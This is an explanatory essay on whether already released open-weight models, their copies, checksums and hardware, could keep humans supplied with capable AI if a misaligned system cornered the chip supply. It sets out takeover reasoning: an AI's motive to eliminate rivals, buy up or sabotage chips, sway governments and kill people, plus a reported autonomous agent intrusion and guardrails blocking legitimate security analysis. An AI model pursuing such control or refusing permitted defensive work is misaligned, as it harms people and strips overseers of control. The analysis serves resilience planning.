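# Could already released open-weight models keep humans supplied with capable AI if a misaligned system cornered the chips?

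## Why control of chips might not shut out rival AI

An open-weight model is an AI model that lets anyone download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A person with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without involving its developer. Many people have already downloaded such models. Their copies could matter if a powerful AI system turned against the people who built it and tried to prevent anyone from building another, an emergency that some AI risk researchers take seriously.

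Suppose the most capable AI in existence, called the frontier system, is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The public may or may not have access to it. Suppose also that it seeks lasting control, so it has to account for what humans might do in ten years as well as this week. Humans could build a second AI, or run one they already have, to work against the first. Foreclosure means trying to prevent this by stopping others from gaining or keeping AI able to compete. Advanced AI needs specialised chips that few companies can make, so the chip supply is an obvious target. The system might buy up output through human intermediaries, sabotage factories, or persuade a government to restrict sales.

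No AI system has cornered the world's chips, and nobody can run a trial of this scenario, so most of the evidence is indirect: AI models' test scores under ordinary conditions, estimates of how much hardware exists, economic models of what a powerful AI would stand to gain, and arguments from first principles.

### The motive to prevent rivals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) gives several reasons why a misaligned superintelligence, an AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, would endanger people. It would seek the matter and energy they depend on, and its building projects could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect. The reason that bears on chips is "competition for control". Humans who had built one superintelligence could build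 another with different goals, and a system with an easy way to eliminate all rivals permanently would probably take it. It would not need to hate humans, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and that nobody can overrule. Yudkowsky made the same point on the *Hard Fork* podcast. According to the news site ForkLog, he described a superintelligence that deliberately kills humans so that no competing system can appear.

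Unlike soldiers or saboteurs, a rival AI could narrow a misaligned system's lead in ability. The threat also recurs, because destroying one laboratory does little about the people who know how to set up the next. A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay about AIs that obey human orders, observed that an AI that attacks first and wins can still be displaced if it can't stop newer AI. According to the essay, if AI progress is fairly gradual, shutting out rivals would probably require hacking to wreck existing projects, then elaborate monitoring to prevent new ones. A misaligned system would face the same practical problem, though without human superiors to restrain it.

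The more patient the system is, the stronger its motive to remove rivals. Suppose it gains one unit of whatever it values in each period it stays in control, and discounts each further period by a factor γ. With no threat, its future is worth 1/(1 − γ). If a rival has a probability p of displacing it in each period, the value drops to 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). For γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, that is a drop from 100 to about 50, so the system would be better off giving up almost half of its expected gains to remove a risk of 1% per period. For γ = 0.9, the same risk reduces the value by about 8%. An impatient system might reasonably leave its rivals alone, but the scenario assumes a patient one.

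A second reason for a misaligned system to take its opponents' chips is that it could use them itself. A frontier system of roughly human ability might still prevail by running very many copies of itself, and each copy needs hardware.

A misaligned system might not bother with chips, because it might be able to kill the people who would build or run rival AI. A footnote in *But why would the AI kill us?* says that killing everyone would be much easier than building a surveillance system good enough to catch every attempt at a competing superintelligence while humans try to subvert it. If that is right, and the system has the means to kill everyone, surviving copies of a model would be useless because nobody would be left to run them. Open weights matter only if many people survive the first attack or the system has reasons to keep them alive. One reply to that piece put the chance that an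 AI takeover involves billions of deaths nearer to 50% than to 99%. That is one person's judgement with no data behind it, but it leaves considerable room for cases in which people survive and the system has to shut out rivals some other way.

An economic argument points in the same direction. Thompson (2025), an economist at the University of Mississippi, modelled a superintelligence that wants to acquire as much as it can, and found that it refrains from taking everything under fairly weak conditions. Where humans can flee to a competing superintelligence, the competition limits how much any of them can take. Where there is only one, it benefits from what humans produce and so has a reason not to ruin them. MIRI rejects the premise of arguments like this, saying that trade protects the weaker party only while the stronger one gains more from trading than from overpowering it, and that people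 stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars. Thompson's argument therefore depends on whether human output would still be worth anything to such a system. Even on Thompson's assumptions, though, a superintelligence has a motive to shut out rivals, because it can take more from humans who cannot leave for a competitor. A monopolist of that kind would keep humans alive and working, but would have good reason to keep them away from any AI that might replace it.

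### Training and inference

Training produces a model's weights. A developer feeds the model enormous quantities of data and adjusts these numbers after each batch, usually on a great many chips working together for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to get output. It doesn't change the weights, and a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the arithmetic used in training.

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a model needs 10^30 arithmetic operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run, and that its developer trained it in one year. The same machines could then run about 300 million copies of it at once. If humans lost those machines and were left with a millionth of that computing power, they could still run about 300 copies around the clock, but training a similar model from scratch would take them a million years.

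Control of new chips would stop training sooner than inference, even though memory often limits inference before arithmetic does and a thousand scattered computers are not equivalent to one large one. A developer trying to keep pace with an advancing frontier needs a steady supply of chips and would fall behind once it ended, while someone running an existing model needs only the machine they already have, for as long as it works. To stop inference quickly, the frontier system would have to target chips that people already own, which is a much larger job than controlling a few factories.

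Running a model takes far less compute than training it, which would keep humans supplied with some AI but would help the frontier system more. If humans can run 300 copies on the chips they have left, the system that holds the original machines can run hundreds of millions.

### What an open-weight release contains

Most people who use AI reach it over the internet, on the developer's servers. If the developer goes out of business or a hostile system takes over the servers, those users lose access. An open-weight release gives them the model itself. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reserves the term for models whose weights the public can download and freely modify and fine-tune. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, at a small fraction of the cost of making it. Someone with the weights could fine-tune a general model for repairing power stations,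 for example, without repeating the original training.

Releases of open-weight models usually leave out the training data and often the full training code. Özcan and colleagues point out that nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without these, so they avoid calling such models "open source". People who hold the weights can use and alter the model, but if every copy disappeared, they could not make it again. To train a stronger successor, they would have to assemble the data and methods themselves and then find the chips, which the frontier system would be trying to control.

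Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once they release it. They can delete the original files, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep copying and sharing them. Licences do little to control how people use these copies. Meta's open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's terms forbade it. Özcan and colleagues consider this lack of control a danger, because users can also remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning and no one can repair the copies afterwards. In the foreclosure scenario, however, it would help humans, because a frontier system that had taken over the developer, its servers and its lawyers would still not control the copies other people held.

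Open-weight models differ greatly in size and capability. In July 2025 Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, hosted more than 200,000 models that generate text, and some of the ten most downloaded were about 400 times the size of others. Larger models tend to be more capable, though size is only a rough guide, and they need larger machines. The popularity of open-weight models is therefore weak evidence of how many people have a copy of a strong one or could run one.

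### The argument as a chain

The hopeful argument that released models would keep humans supplied with capable AI depends on several conditions all holding. Copies of the weights have to survive, along with machines that can run them, electricity, and people who know how to use them. The models have to be capable enough for the work people need, or people have to be able to improve them enough with the resources they have left. The models also have to be trustworthy, because one that the frontier system had tampered with, or that began cooperating with it once the two were in contact, would do more harm than having no model. Finally, the help has to come in time to change the outcome, so a plan for isolating a hijacked data centre would have to be ready before the system moved elsewhere.

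The argument fails if any one of these five conditions fails completely, so moderate confidence in each condition gives rather little confidence in the whole argument. If each condition has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8^5, or about 33%. At 95% each, it is 77%. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the conditions are not independent. A system thorough enough to hunt down privately owned machines would probably have hunted down copies of the weights as well, so evidence that one condition had failed would make others less likely to hold.

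Partial success at each step would still leave humans with some help from open-weight models, and how much that help is worth depends on what they want to do with it. Small models might survive on millions of laptops while nearly all the machines that can run the largest ones are gone. People who can test a model's computer code but not its advice on strategy might trust only the code. Help that takes three months to organise would be useful in a struggle that lasts for years, but not in one that is over in a week.

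### Two claims that sound alike

People who find comfort in open weights often conflate the claim that humans would keep useful AI assistants with the more ambitious claim that they would keep an AI able to match the frontier system. The first can be true even if the second is false, and evidence for the first often doesn't support the second.

Already released models would remain more useful for some tasks than for others. A fixed-difficulty task gets no harder when the opponent is more capable. Translating the manual for a water-treatment plant, for example, is no harder because a superintelligence exists. A model that could do it before the crisis can do it during the crisis, provided that somebody can run it. Success at an adversarial task depends on being better than an opponent who responds, as when defenders try to keep intruders out of a network while the intruders study the defences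 and adapt. A model's score on last year's tests is weak evidence of how it would do at such a task, because the result depends on how it compares with the opponent. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect the weaker side to be hopelessly outmatched. Lawfare quotes their image of "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army. Others dispute how far weaker AIs in many hands could hold a stronger one in check, but even a reader who accepts the image could grant that the weaker side would still benefit from help with fixed-difficulty tasks such as treating the sick and reading maps.

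The motive for shutting out rivals bears mainly on the ambitious claim. The rival MIRI has in mind is a second superintelligence, and a model that someone downloaded before the crisis is unlikely to be one. Such a model could still trouble the frontier system by helping people with tasks that don't require an equal, or by helping them build something stronger. Building something stronger at full scale would take a new training run, which requires chips. A frontier system that controlled only the supply of new chips might therefore prevent an equal while leaving humans with many AI assistants, which would refute the ambitious claim and confirm the modest one.

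## Whether the copies could be erased

A frontier system that controlled the supply of new chips could also try to destroy the models people already have. It would have to destroy every copy of every open-weight model capable enough to threaten it, because people could make more from any complete copy that survived. The difficulty depends on how many complete copies exist and whether one event could destroy most of them.

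### What download counts measure

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, counted 2.045 billion downloads of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models in 2026, up to mid-August, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Google's models had 418 million and Meta's 227 million (Fortune, 2026). Alibaba claims more than 3 billion for Qwen, but that figure includes other platforms.

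A download counted by Hugging Face can involve much less than a full copy of a model. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* says the platform counts every request for certain small files, by default a settings file such as config.json. This includes requests that ask only for a file's description and fetch none of its contents. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, has a settings file of 7 kilobytes and a full size of 1.56 terabytes. A program that fetches only the settings file gets about one part in 200 million of the model but still adds one to the count. An automated test that starts on a fresh virtual machine every hour could add 24 downloads a day without leaving a lasting copy. In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, written for Hugging Face's research data group, yjernite lists virtual machines, local caches and spam among the reasons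 to distrust the numbers.

Counting only unique downloads gives much smaller totals. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found 1.7 billion for all of the platform's models over its whole history to that point. By the ordinary count, Qwen alone passed that figure in less than eight months of 2026. The periods differ and use has grown, but repeated requests probably explain much of the gap.

The counts for individual large models also vary widely. The table compares two Hugging Face listings, Moonshot's *Kimi-K2* (2025) and *Kimi K2.5*, with a later Moonshot listing from 2026. Each model has about a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights.

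| Model | Earlier listing | Later listing |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.35 million | 1.87 million |
| Kimi K2-Instruct-0905 | 20,800 | 1.38 million |
| Kimi K2-Instruct | 96,300 | 823,000 |
| Kimi K2-Thinking | 220,000 | 156,000 |
| Kimi K2-Base | 4,700 | 9,900 |

These figures reflect recent activity, so they can fall while the number of saved copies rises. They show that many people and programs use the models, but we can't reliably estimate from them how many disks hold a copy.

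Converted models are better evidence that outsiders hold copies. Volunteers often convert a model to GGUF, a file format that suits ordinary computers, which requires the full weights. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the platform's mid-year report, lists 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, only 54 of them published by Qwen itself. So outsiders must have held complete Qwen weights many thousands of times, although one person may have made hundreds of conversions and some will have deleted the originals.

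### Small models and very large ones

Most downloads are of models that would be little help in an emergency. According to the AI Wire, models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and models with over 100 billion account for 1%. One small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. It turns text into lists of numbers so that software can search the text, but it cannot answer questions or write programs.

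Far fewer people are likely to keep a model like Kimi K3. A user's copy on Hugging Face has 96 weight files, most of them about 17 gigabytes each. Downloading them all at 100 megabits per second would take about 35 hours. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run the model, so most individuals have no everyday reason to save it. Many people use K3 through a cloud service and never receive the weights.

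Storing K3 is much easier than running it, however. The whole model fits on one 2-terabyte hard disk, which anyone could keep in a drawer. A university or a hobbyist without suitable chips could preserve K3 and give the disk to someone who had them.

To erase the small Qwen models, a frontier system would have to search an enormous number of laptops and phones. There may be only hundreds or thousands of complete copies of K3, though, and many of them are probably in data centres that are easy to locate.

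### Dependence on Hugging Face

If Hugging Face disappeared, people who already had copies would keep them, but everyone else would lose the main place to get one. Volunteers' conversions, and re-uploads such as the user's copy of K3, protect a model if its developer deletes the original, but many are stored on Hugging Face's own servers and would disappear too.

Some copies are stored elsewhere. Alibaba runs a separate model-hosting platform, ModelScope. NVIDIA's catalogue entry *GLM-5.2* offers the weights of a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page for Dell customers lists a server that companies can buy to run K3 on their own premises. Cloud companies that sell access to open-weight models also need the weights on their machines. Hugging Face (2026) reported that over 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue,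 have verified accounts on its platform. An account is weak evidence that a company has stored a model, but some of these companies will have done so.

An AI agent has already broken into Hugging Face. The mid-year report, as summarised by The AI Wire, calls this the first known case of an autonomous agent carrying out a sustained intrusion on its own initiative. The summary doesn't mention any models being lost, and wiping almost 3 million public repositories would be a larger job than getting in. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack code with closed frontier models, safety guardrails blocked the work, so they finished it with a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

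In September 2026 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. It promised that the platform would stay open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep at least part of that promise. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) argued that cheaper and more plentiful models leave more of the industry's profit to the chip maker. Axios also suggested watching whether Nvidia uses its ownership to steer developers towards itself.

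In the foreclosure scenario, the purchase matters mainly because it would put the main source of chips and the main source of weights under one owner. A system that gained control of Nvidia's management or internal network might then reach both. Nvidia's own model catalogue would also stop being an independent backup for Hugging Face. The purchase would not affect files already on other people's disks, and the companies remain separate for now. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* gives the first half of 2027 as the expected closing date.

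### What a ban could do

A government could remove many copies by banning them, without hacking anything. The September 2026 edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* reports that Washington had debated a ban in the previous six weeks and decided against it. The Energy Mag reports that Nvidia named government restrictions on open-source AI and on Chinese models as a risk to the Hugging Face business.

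A US ban could stop American developers from releasing new weights and force American hosts to take existing ones down, but neither a ban nor a developer can recall files that people have already saved. Halting downloads can still slow a model's spread, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out. The institute was writing about dangerous models that criminals might misuse, but a misaligned system that persuaded a government to act for it would face the same limits.

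A ban would probably reduce the number of large models more than the number of small ones. Companies with lawyers and regular audits would delete a forbidden model, while someone with a small model on an old laptop might not even hear about the law. Companies and universities own most of the machines that can run something like K3, so their compliance could remove many of the most useful copies. People who secretly kept copies would also find it harder to tell others about them.

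American law would have less effect on new releases from China, where many of the strongest open-weight models come from. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, had open weights, and that Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. Beijing could restrict new Chinese releases itself, and The Next Web reports that it has been considering limits on overseas access to the country's best models. If both governments acted, the copies already in circulation would survive but fall further behind the frontier each month.

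### The arithmetic of erasure

Suppose n copies of a model exist and the frontier system destroys each one independently with probability p. The chance that it destroys them all is p^n. For 1,000 copies, this is about 0.004% if p = 0.99 and about 37% if p = 0.999. The results differ because about ten copies survive on average in the first case and only about one in the second. To have a reasonable chance of destroying every copy, the system must be almost sure to destroy each one, including copies it does not know about.

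These probabilities are invented, and the assumption of independence overstates the humans' chances. A system that deleted copies one at a time would alert people, who would start hiding disks. It would do better to attack all the copies at once through something they share, such as a flaw in a widely used operating system or a malicious update to the software that runs the models. A ban would work the same way, but more slowly.

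If each of n copies is lost independently with probability p, and a common cause destroys every copy with probability c, the chance of losing them all is c + (1 − c)p^n. With n = 1,000 and p = 0.99, raising c from zero to 1% increases that chance from 0.004% to about 1.004%. Increasing the number of copies to a million would still leave the risk at 1%. Large download counts therefore give little reassurance against an attack that could destroy every copy, even if every download were a real copy.

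Offline copies help because an attack over a network cannot reach them. Suppose people also keep m copies on disconnected disks, and the system finds and destroys each one independently with probability q. The chance of losing every copy is then q^m × (c + (1 − c)p^n). With 20 such disks and q = 0.9, the risk falls from about 1% to 0.12%, a larger reduction than a million extra copies on networked machines would give. With 50 disks it falls to about 0.005%.

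The disks have to be independent, because twenty in one building could burn together or fall under one court order. A disk also stops being offline when someone connects it to a computer to run the model, so a careful owner would copy it first and put the original back. At a typical hard-disk speed of 150 megabytes per second, copying K3 takes about three hours. If people doubled the number of copies every three hours, one surviving disk would become more than 1,000 in 30 hours, provided its owner came forward and there were enough blank disks.

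### What makes a surviving copy usable

Someone who finds a disk with K3 on it needs to know that the files are complete and genuine, and can test this with checksums. A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents, and changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the code. Hugging Face, for example, displays a 64-character checksum for a 4.86-gigabyte weight file from an unrelated model, made with a standard method called SHA-256. The owner of a copy runs the same calculation and compares the result with the published one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 checksum.

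An attacker who controlled the hosting site could replace both a file and its published checksum, so people would need a record of the checksums made before the crisis and stored somewhere else. The checksums for all 96 of K3's weight files total 6,144 characters, which would fit on a few sheets of paper. Without such a record, owners who had never been in contact could compare their checksums with each other, and agreement among many of them would be good evidence that nobody had altered the files since release. Checksums would not detect corruption from before the model's release. Converted and compressed versions have different checksums from the originals, so each would need its own record.

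Checksums also allow people to rebuild a model from damaged copies. If each of K3's 96 weight files has a 1% chance of being unreadable on an old disk, the chance that all of them are readable is 0.99^96, or about 38%. With two such disks, a file is lost only if it is unreadable on both, so the chance of recovering the full set rises to about 99%.

The weights can't run without other software. K3's repository includes several small program files, one of which prepares text for the model. Someone who saved only the 96 large files would not have these. Moonshot's page gives commands for running K3 with programs such as vLLM and SGLang, but the commands download those programs from the internet and, in some cases, the model from Hugging Face. An offline copy therefore also needs compatible versions of these programs and the drivers that let the operating system use the chips. Automatic updates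 could also do harm in a crisis. By default, Hugging Face's software keeps downloaded files on the user's disk but fetches a new version when the online one changes, so an attacker who altered the online files could send bad versions to people who already had good copies.

People also have to know how to set all this up. In a developer survey that Mozilla published, 23% of respondents named the complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling as a challenge with open models, and 22% named a lack of specialised support. They were working in ordinary conditions, with manuals and colleagues online. A small model already running on a laptop could explain some of the steps for starting a larger one, but it could not supply a missing driver. Groups that wanted a dependable reserve would have to practise starting the model with the network disconnected, while they could still download anything missing.

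## The hardware needed to run them

Anyone with a saved copy of a model also needs a machine that can run it. The machine needs enough memory to hold the weights, and its processor has to read that memory quickly, or the answers come too slowly to be much use. A few numbers about the model are enough to estimate both requirements.

### Memory and speed

A machine that runs a model keeps all the parameters in memory. It also needs memory for the context, the text the model is currently handling, including the user's request and the answer so far.

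memory needed ≈ parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

The model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. For each new token, the processor rereads the parameters it needs from memory. When a machine serves one person, this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the processor can read per second, limits how fast the model can write.

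tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

In a conventional model, the processor uses every parameter for every token. Many of the largest open-weight models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides most of the parameters into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists 256 experts in each of 75 layers of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. For each token, each of these layers picks eight experts and also uses one that is always active, so the model uses only about 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters. The processor therefore reads fewer parameters per token, but the hardware still needs enough memory to hold all of them, because the next token may need any of the experts.

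At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, GLM-5.2's weights take up about 372 gigabytes, and the processor reads about 20 gigabytes of them per token. A machine with a memory bandwidth of 800 gigabytes per second could therefore generate at most 40 tokens a second. With a conventional model of the same size, the processor would have to read all the weights for each token, so the limit would be about two tokens a second.

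The memory formula is fairly accurate. It gives 419 gigabytes for *GLM 5.2 Alis MLX Dynamic 4.5bpw*, a version that averages about 4.5 bits per parameter and takes up 424. The working memory is small for short conversations but grows with the context. A related version, *GLM 5.2 Alis MLX Dynamic 3.5bpw*, needs about 331 gigabytes for a short conversation and 376 for a context of a million tokens.

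Speculative decoding offers a way around the speed ceiling. A small helper model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so reading the weights once can yield more than one token. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published by the vLLM project, which makes one of the main programs for running models, reports that this raised Kimi K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per pass for code and similar work, but only 2.6 for creative writing.

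### Quantization

At 16 bits per parameter, GLM-5.2 takes up about 1.5 terabytes. Quantization shrinks a model by rounding its parameters so that each needs fewer bits. This reduces the memory needed and the data read from it by the same factor, so a quantized model usually runs faster too. The rounding also changes some of the model's answers.

Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized models, measured how often its versions of GLM-5.2 chose the same next token as the original. According to Unsloth's *GLM-5.2-GGUF*, the 4-bit version is "generally lossless", the 2-bit version agrees about 82% of the time and the 1-bit version about 76%. The bit labels are approximate. The 1-bit version, which is 86% smaller than the original, averages a little over two bits per parameter because makers of quantized models keep the most sensitive parts at higher precision.

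The method of rounding can matter as much as the number of bits. inferencerlabs' *GLM-5.2-MLX-Q4i* gives results for the previous model, GLM-5.1. An ordinary 4.5-bit version matched 90% of the original's tokens, while a 4.8-bit version tuned for accuracy matched 98%, about as many as an ordinary 8.5-bit version.

Both publishers were testing their own products, and agreement on the next token is an indirect measure of quality. Many disagreements are harmless, such as "large" for "big", but a single wrong digit can ruin a calculation. Tests on whole tasks are more informative. In *Fitting a high-quality REAP-less GLM-5.2 onto 4x DGX Spark*, a developer cut the model from 1.5 terabytes to 410 gigabytes and lost no more than about two points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Those problems are easy for a model of this size, though, and small errors are more likely to accumulate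 over a long task. Four bits seems a reasonable assumption for planning. One or two bits would be a last resort for people with nothing larger than a 256-gigabyte machine.

### What owners have measured

A Mac Studio with an M3 Ultra chip and 512 gigabytes of memory can hold all of GLM-5.2 at 4.8 bits, and inferencerlabs measured 15.8 tokens a second on one. That is about 12 words a second, faster than most people read. The machine's memory bandwidth is about 800 gigabytes per second, so the formula's ceiling is 33 tokens a second. The measured speed is a little under half of that, partly because the formula leaves out the time spent on arithmetic and on reading the context. *1-bit GLM-5.2 GGUF vs. Claude 4.8 Opus vs. GPT-5.5* reports 21.6 tokens a second for the 1-bit version on a Mac with half the memory.

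Several small machines can share a model. Nvidia's DGX Spark is a desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, and *GLM-5.2 (unpruned) @ 200K context on 4× DGX Spark* reports 27 tokens a second from four of them with speculative decoding. *GLM-5.2 IQ4_XS on 4× GB10* reports only 6.28 tokens a second from four machines of the same class running different software. The owner of the faster setup followed someone else's published instructions but still had to rebuild the software from scratch because an automatic step had mixed in newer code. People who had the machines but not the instructions might get a quarter of the speed, or fail to run the model at all.

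Ordinary computer memory is cheaper than the memory attached to a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, but it is much slower. *Performance report UD-Q3_K_XL on RTX 5090 + 384GB DDR5*, by SlavikF, describes running a 3-bit version of GLM-5.2 on a computer with a 32-gigabyte gaming GPU, with most of the weights in ordinary memory. The model wrote about four tokens a second, and one answer took almost 13 minutes. Someone could still leave such a machine to answer a question overnight.

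Writing speed matters less when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with software tools, because it must also read the results of each step. The owner of the four faster machines logged 3.2 million tokens read and 16,600 written in one run, a ratio of 192 to 1. Reading speed depends mostly on how fast the chip does arithmetic, because it can process many tokens of a prompt at once. The developer who shrank the model to 410 gigabytes measured a reading speed of about 512 tokens a second on a similar cluster. At that rate, reading the 3.2 million tokens would take about 1 hour 45 minutes, while writing the 16,600 at 27 tokens a second would take ten minutes. Software can save much of the reading time by storing what it has already processed, since each step repeats most of the previous prompt.

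Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many for any of these machines even at roughly 4 bits per parameter. According to vLLM, it barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that vLLM calls for at least eight GB300 chips, and several servers of that size to handle many users. Enough older chips can also run K3. Hyperstack, which rents out chips, ran it in July 2026 on 32 H100s, which Nvidia launched in 2022, at $64 an hour. A university with an ageing cluster might be able to run K3, but hardly any household could.

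### Capability by tier of hardware

Mozilla compared the best open-weight models that fit on different kinds of hardware, using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. On 1 September 2026, the best open-weight model of any size was three points below the top of the index. The best that fits on one server was 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one GPU was 23 points below. Tom's Hardware gives the scores of the one-server and one-GPU models as 52.6 and 40. Hardware limits therefore accounted for seven of the 10 points lost on one server and 20 of the 23 lost on one GPU.

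A model that fits on one GPU may still need far more memory than a gaming card has. Tom's Hardware gives the example of Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, which runs on a single B300 chip but needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory, more than five times what the best gaming cards have.

The best evidence on gaming cards is from August 2025, when Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that a single card costing under $2,500 could run models equal to the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B, released in July 2025, scored 53 on the version of the index used then, while OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 52. But o1 was four points ahead on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Epoch also warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may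 be longer. Epoch's list of its work on the subject, *Open-weight models*, includes no later update of the estimate.

Machines such as the DGX Spark fall between a gaming card and a server. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.2, has 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active. *I tried running GLM-5.3-Flash 320B on 2 DGX Spark units* reports that Morishige had earlier run a 2-bit version on a single machine at 17.7 tokens a second. Ten short tasks took 15 minutes because the model reasoned at length before answering. *GLM-5.3-Flash running on 2x DGX Spark (sm_121) day-0* reports that a pair of machines wrote code at about 25 tokens a second.

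Small models have improved quickly, and some people expect this to continue. In a conference talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, one practitioner, Osman (2026), predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one 32-gigabyte gaming card in roughly 18 months. Such a model would have to come out before the misaligned system cut off the chips, because after that, owners of gaming cards would mostly be limited to the small models already available.

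### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI measures the world's AI hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that could do the same amount of arithmetic. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million in January 2026. By May it was about 20 million, according to Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If their share has stayed the same, about 5.8 million H100-equivalents belong to everyone else. Chinese companies, smaller cloud companies and the developer xAI own some of these. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a significant minority of the world's total to "other" customers, without a further breakdown. Its figures exclude chips smuggled into China.

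OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. In a crisis, their staff might have models and skills but no machines. The big cloud companies use many of their chips for other work, such as choosing advertisements, and You's analysis found that the leading AI developers were not using a large part of the world's capacity. If humans kept control of a cloud company, they could switch its chips from that other work to running open-weight models.

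Epoch's count excludes gaming GPUs, and nobody seems to have a good count of the home machines that could run a large model. The inferencerlabs version of GLM-5.2, which needs a Mac with 512 gigabytes of memory, was downloaded 1,528 times in a month. Because download counts are unreliable, that suggests anywhere from hundreds to a few thousand interested owners. Far more people could own such a Mac and never have tried the model.

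### How many assistants could run

A data centre can serve far more people per chip than a home machine can, mainly because it processes several users' tokens together. This is called batching, and it lets the processor read a set of weights once and use it for every user whose tokens need it.

Mixture-of-experts models benefit from this only when there are many users. If each token used a random eight of the 256 experts in each layer of GLM-5.2, four users would need about 30 different experts between them, almost four times as many as one user, so sharing would save very little. A thousand users would need all 256, which is only 32 times as many as one user. The owner of the four DGX Sparks saw a modest gain from small batches, with a total of 52.5 tokens a second for four users compared with 27 for one.

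NVIDIA has measured how many agents GLM-5.2 can serve at once. In its test, a typical request had 64,000 tokens of input and 400 of output, and the system could reuse earlier computation for 90% of the input.

| Chips | Agent sessions at once | Sessions per chip | Median tokens per second in each session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 H200 | 32 | 1.3 | 52 |
| 16 H200 | 24 | 1.5 | 54 |
| 16 B200 | 64 | 4.0 | 57 |
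| 20 B200 | 128 | 6.4 | 65 |

The B200 is newer and faster than the H200, and it ran a 4-bit version of the model while the H200 ran an 8-bit one. The setups in the second and fourth rows also perform better because they use one group of chips to process prompts and another to generate answers.

An H200 does arithmetic at the same rate as an H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. If each H100-equivalent ran 1.3 assistants of GLM-5.2's ability, the 5.8 million outside the five largest owners could run about 7.5 million assistants at once. If humans kept only 1% of that hardware, they could run about 75,000. Running 30,000 would take roughly 23,000 H200s, a little over 0.1% of the world's capacity.

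These figures are probably too high for a real emergency. Nvidia's engineers tuned the test for their own chips, but the surviving hardware would include chips from Google, Huawei and others that need different software. An H100 also has less memory than an H200, so a server with eight H100s (640 gigabytes) could not hold the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2. Most of the chips would already be in use. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so people would have to decide which uses to stop. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, 1% of the hardware outside the five companies would support several thousand assistants.

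Home machines would add fewer assistants of this quality. If 10,000 people each ran GLM-5.2 on a large workstation, they would add 10,000 assistants, each running at about a third of the speed in Nvidia's test. Gaming cards could add many more by running smaller models, which would handle translation or simple programming but struggle with longer tasks.

### Splitting a model across the internet

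People with small machines could also pool them over the internet. Sixteen gaming cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each have 512 gigabytes in total, enough to hold GLM-5.2 at 4 bits per weight. Each card would hold about five of the model's 78 layers and send its results to the next card.

The main problem is delay, because each token has to pass through all 16 machines before the model can start on the next one. If each step over the network takes 50 milliseconds, a token takes 0.8 seconds plus computing time, so one user gets at most 1.25 tokens a second. Speculative decoding that yields three tokens per pass would raise that limit to 3.75. Batching would let the chain serve many users at once, since each machine can work on one person's token while the others work on other people's, but it would not make any one answer faster.

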